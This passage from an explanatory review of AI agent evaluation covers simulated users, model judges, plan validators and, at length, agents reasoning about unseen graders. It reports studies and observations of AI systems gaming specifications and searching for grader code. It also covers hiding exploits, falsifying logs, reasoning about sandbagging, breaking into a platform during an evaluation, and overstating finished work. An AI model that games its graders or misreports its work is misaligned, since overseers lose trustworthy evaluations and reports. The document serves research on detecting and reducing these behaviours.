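Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 such tasks with seven different simulated users. Depending on the simulated user, the agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across all tasks and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks. A developer who tested two agents, each with a different simulator, could easily mistake the simulators' effect for a difference between the agents.

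Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users followed their instructions, which told them to give information only when the agent asked for it. The most common violation was giving it too early, for example by opening the conversation with a name and phone number. This happened 480 times, and the agent's success rate was only 4 points lower on average when it did. The user strayed from its goal or gave up on it in 134 cases, and these lowered the success rate by 52 points.

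On telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47% of conversations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1-mini. Reward therefore can't show which simulators reveal too much. Early disclosure still changes what the benchmark tests. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user volunteered information. Training on those conversations could reward an agent that hasn't learned to ask for information.

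A simulator that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People often wrote short messages, left out details and complained when something went wrong, while the simulators tended to write polite, complete messages. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people improved some of its habits but made it less like them overall.

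Simulated results can also be too low. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks according to how often an agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, its success rate with people was 39.0%. Chance probably explains some of this, since an agent with a 31% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 16% of the time.

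Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so the agent's average success rate across difficulty levels was 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. The average also hid a difference between speakers of Standard American English, with whom the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, and speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom it succeeded 39.4% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer should not rely on the simulated result.

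### Model judges and rubrics

A model judge can assess plans, reports and conversations that no program can score, but it can go wrong if it lacks important information. Liao and Liang asked a judge to read the logs of failed ALFWorld runs and choose a repair. Its choices lost 0.53 compared with the agent's own trial runs, because the logs didn't show what was inside closed containers. When they told the judge the contents, the loss fell to 0.19.

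Model judges also tend to favour long answers, a polished style and text like their own. In the code reviews described earlier, for example, three models accepted more of their own wrong implementations than of other models'.

Zhou and colleagues found a different bias when GPT-5.1 rated the same customer conversations as the people who had taken part in them. On short rating scales, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than the participants did for seeming human and 0.83 higher for whether the user would want to use it again, but slightly lower for task success. Optimising an agent against this judge would do little to fix an awkward manner, because the judge already rates that manner highly.

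The automatic database check didn't match people's judgement either. People rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those that passed. They aren't necessarily right in these cases, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. A developer who cares about both customer satisfaction and policy compliance needs to measure them separately.

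Optimisation can widen the gap between a judge's score and real quality. Wahi's production system adopted its judge's vocabulary, which raised its score without improving quality. Wahi also reports an incident in which corrupted labels led the optimisation to remove useful, correct compliance rules. Both are isolated incidents, so they can't show how quality changes as optimisation continues.

A *rubric* is a list of specific criteria that the judge marks instead of giving one overall impression. This should reduce the influence of length and style, because a longer answer doesn't automatically meet more criteria. It also shows which requirement an answer failed. For UserProxyBench, a model wrote four to eight criteria for each task and had to quote the instruction each one came from. A second model then reviewed the criteria for problems such as duplicates and impossible requirements.

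A judge can still misapply a good rubric. Jain and Sandhu used a program to compare the simulated users' actions in the telecom tasks with the actions they were supposed to take. It found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion in the rubric. In 20 conversations, the judge had passed a criterion directly relevant to the missing action. Similarly, one simulated user claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did so. A program can detect this from the record of actions, so it is better to use the judge only for qualities that a program can't measure.

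### Plan validators

Classical planning can check a plan without a judge because it uses a formal description of the domain. A state is a set of facts, and each action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. Starting from the state $s_0$, a validator checks each action $a_t$ and updates the state:

$$\text{pre}(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = \big(s_{t-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_t)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_t).$$

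A plan simulator accepts a plan if every action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action and the final state satisfies the goal. The plan's length and the quality of its explanation make no difference. *SIMMER* (2026) uses this kind of simulator to test plans written by language models, and looks for *latent failures*, mistakes that spread unnoticed through later states and sometimes can't be undone. Tracking the state outside the language model reduced these failures by up to 72%.

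The remaining error is in the description of the domain. Suppose a kitchen robot has to heat soup in a metal pan, and the description doesn't mention that metal must not go in the microwave. The validator will accept a plan that puts the pan straight in. A search for the shortest plan will also rank it above pouring the soup into a bowl first, which takes an extra step. Missing preconditions often make plans shorter, so this kind of search is good at finding them. A language model may also write the description. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system in which a language model predicts the preconditions and effects of actions, so a wrong prediction can make a bad plan count as valid.

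A validator also doesn't show whether a particular agent can carry out a valid plan. Liao and Liang gave a classical planner full information about ALFWorld. In 29 of 30 failed runs, the best repair was an action the planner had suggested, but applying its suggestion at the earliest possible step lost 0.14, because the agent often needed the help elsewhere. They then took the planner's suggestion at each step and used ten trial runs by the deployed agent to choose where to apply it. This came within 0.01 of the result from testing every candidate, with 19% as many runs. In WebShop, a similar hint was the best repair in at most 29% of runs. For one agent there, the combined method did no better than accepting a language model's first suggestion, and for the other it did worse than a single run with randomness turned off.

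## When the agent guesses what an unseen evaluator wants

An agent with no test, simulator or judge to consult may work towards what it guesses an unseen evaluator will reward. It can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually a program or another model, scores its attempts. Working out what the grader checks raises the score on almost any task, so training can strengthen that skill along with the ones the developers wanted. If the agent does the same in ordinary work, it is using its guess about a grader as a proxy evaluator, even though there may be no grader.

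High training scores don't show whether an agent is pursuing the developers' intention or the grader's approval, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of looking for a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

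### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described signs of such guessing in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, whether or not its conclusion is right.

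Researchers studied a stage of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before any safety training. In one test, the model faced an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another, which gave it an incentive to falsify a log, it speculated that the scorer might look for certain keywords. It also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be assessing it.

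This reasoning became more common during that stage. In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of this kind. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because metagaming increased in the log test while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

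In a question-answering test, some versions of the instructions said that a high score would block the model's release, and others said that a low score would. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only when a high score would block release, which gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose.

Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of the capability stage and the released model, the share of responses with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible programming task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the question-answering test. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing its guesses down.

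Reviewers found much less metagaming in ordinary use, confirming it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only guesses that the model wrote down and a monitor flagged.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't report how often the guesses were wrong, but they point out that a model can correctly recognise a safety test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. An error rate would be hard to define because the model often considered several possible graders in one response and sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably.

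Some agents look for the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 from this training stage searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal this. They also cite METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that the agents did so mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

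Written reasoning is still weak evidence of what drives a model's behaviour. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya used, the model reasoned more and more about oversight during the stage, but it was about as likely to misbehave at the end as at the start. To find out whether a model's guess about the grader affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the guess and see whether the behaviour changes.

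### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues measured *reward-seeking*, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking even if it has no concept of a grader, while a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

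A statement in the prompt about what the grader wants would be a poor way to change the belief. The model might not believe it, or might recognise the test and choose the answer that looks best. The researchers instead train the model on invented documents:

1. They pick two options that exclude each other, such as two ways of building a list in Python.
2. They generate thousands of articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one option and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
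3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their choices.

Let $R$ be the share of answers that use option $f$, and let $G$ and $D$ stand for the grader and the other authority. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ that the other authority prefers the alternative. If the model uses $f$ in 70% of answers when the grader prefers it and in 30% when the other authority does, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

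The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing. In early trials with one authority at a time, models trained to please a particular authority responded about equally to documents about any authority. When the documents instead described two authorities with opposing preferences, the method, tested on short Python tasks, correctly identified which authority each of the three models had been trained to please.

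The method also detected training in reward hacking. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. The Redwood researchers who had trained both models also had the impression that the second had picked up hacking less strongly.

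Højmark and colleagues then compared early and late versions of o3 from the capability stage. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
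|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. Its 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted. But the documents also contain a lot about honesty, which could make a model more honest whichever side the grader takes, and both sets reduced the early version's promise-breaking well below its original rate. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

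The gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training when averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three choices of coding style, although the trend varied between tasks. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't establish how the released model behaves. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out some difference between the documents that favours one authority. On some tasks the models seldom recalled the invented facts, which would make the gap too small. A large gap shows that a model follows the belief it was given about the grader, but doesn't show what it would guess without one.

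### How often models game a specification

Some researchers call reward hacking *specification gaming*. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured it in eight settings.

In some of these settings, the model has to infer what would earn a good assessment. For example, a customer-service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. It could improve its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers, so the researchers measured how much more often it did this with angry customers than with friendly ones. In other settings, the model can see how it will be scored. One agent had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. It read the scoring program, found that only the format affected the score, and invented a summary for the empty file.

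Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models all date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings, about four times the original rate, but only 43% in the others. Most of these models had trained heavily on mathematics and code, so the pattern fits the idea that they carry over habits from graded tasks.

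Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

More reasoning at run time had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed specifications more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed specifications at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. If careful thought about the grader caused most of the gaming, we would expect a clearer trend.

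When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Forbidding the particular exploit reduced gaming for nearly all models, but developers can forbid only exploits that somebody has already thought of.

### Apparent success on work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that agents often try to make their work look successful at the expense of doing it well. He calls this *apparent-success-seeking* and finds it worst on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. He reports that agents skip the hard parts, claim to have finished, play down problems and sometimes cheat without clearly saying so.

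Most of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach". Another agent ran a set-up script that printed errors, and reported only that the job was done. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

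He suspects that poor grading in training is the main cause. Suppose an agent can complete a difficult step half the time, and the grader notices 80% of failed attempts but only 20% of omissions. The agent then loses marks 40% of the time if it tries the step and 20% of the time if it leaves it out. Training would favour leaving the step out, even though an agent that tried it would succeed half the time.

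These are detailed observations by an experienced user, but they are not a measurement. Greenblatt often runs agents for long periods without supervision on unusually hard tasks, which he says makes the problems more common and more visible. He also mentions reports that OpenAI's coding agent oversells its work less. His observations are consistent with the attempts to reproduce machine learning papers described earlier, in which agents also claimed far more successes than they achieved. Those results don't show why the agents overclaimed, and at least three explanations involve no guess about a grader.

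An agent with low ability may not notice that its work is incomplete. Greenblatt's main reply is that agents often admit the problem as soon as he asks whether they followed all the instructions. But the question prompts the agent to check, and may suggest that something is wrong. He describes asking an agent to look for problems when there were none, after which it kept asking him where the problem was. A fairer test would put the same question to agents that had finished and agents that had not. The set-up script is harder to explain by low ability, because the errors were already in the output and the agent later acknowledged them.

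Agents may oversell their work because they imitate people, who do the same in the text that models learn from. Greenblatt adds that agents tend to continue in the style of whatever they have just read, including another agent's misleading report. Imitating people can't easily explain why gaming increased after reinforcement learning, but models can also imitate other models. In the pair with the smallest increase, the starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning, and may have picked up some of their habits.

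Training can reinforce a simple rule that happened to score well, even if the agent has no idea of a grader. Opus 4.5, for example, often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text. It could have learned this from training runs that penalised length or cut it off. An agent that stops when its self-test passes may be following a similar rule.

Greenblatt leans towards this last explanation. He thinks a mixture of habits drives most of the behaviour, not a single coherent goal of looking successful, and he doesn't see it as deliberate sabotage. His evidence therefore supports the claim that hard-to-check work often looks better than it is, but gives little reason to think the agents have a particular evaluator in mind. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help to show whether an agent oversells its work out of habit or because of a guess about the grader. If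 the overselling depends on a guess, documents stating that graders reward frank reports of failure should reduce it, whereas a fixed habit should change much less.

If the agent is guessing what the user wants, the user can tell it how they will assess the work and that an honest report of an unfinished task is acceptable. If it is acting out of habit, the user needs checks that don't rely on the agent's report. Greenblatt used exit checklists and separate reviewing agents, and estimates that such tailored measures solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. The measures also slowed the work, and persuasive reports sometimes misled the reviewers, as they do other model judges.

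He sees about a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on tasks like his own. He thinks the problem will very likely persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

If evaluators can't check an answer, they want the agent to say what it believes. The problem of training it to do so is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" refers to facts the evaluator can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

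In the model, an agent answers a factual question, such as whether a piece of code is correct. The evaluator makes its own best guess from what it can see, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An *honest* agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

According to the first theorem, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Suppose a reviewer always approves code with a certain subtle bug, which occurs in 10% of programs, and judges all other code correctly. An agent that recognises the bug and reports it honestly earns the reward 90% of the time. An agent that predicts the reviewer's verdict earns it every time, so it reproduces the reviewer's mistake even though it recognises the bug.

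The reviewer's mistakes change what training rewards only if the agent can predict them. If the reviewer instead gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of programs, the agent couldn't tell which ones. The honest answer would match the verdict 90% of the time and the opposite answer only 10%, so honesty would still earn the most reward, though training would be slower.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

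- A fully capable agent chooses the best possible policy for the reward it trained on, however circumstances change.
- The agent makes one decision for one reward, and its answer affects nothing except that reward.
- The best policy depends on how likely different states of the world are.
- The agent and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
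- The evaluator rewards agreement with the best guess that its information allows.

Even then, the result holds for "almost all" such problems, so there may be rare exceptions. It depends mostly on the first assumption. If the reward is agreement with the evaluator and the agent is perfect at earning rewards, it has to agree with the evaluator. Real agents are not perfect, and one that can't predict the evaluator's mistakes may do best by telling the truth. The theorem is therefore more a warning about what agents may do as they improve than a description of current ones.

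The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Honest agents and evaluation simulators give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. If the training method does not favour one agent over another with equal reward, it may produce either kind. Their answers differ only after training, for example when someone asks about code with a bug too subtle for the reviewer to catch.

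This result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods may favour one kind of agent over the other, for instance because one is easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't show which. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on inspection of a model's internal workings, which could reward something other than its answers. Giving the evaluator better tools would also help, because it would make mistakes on fewer questions, though some facts would probably always be out of its reach.
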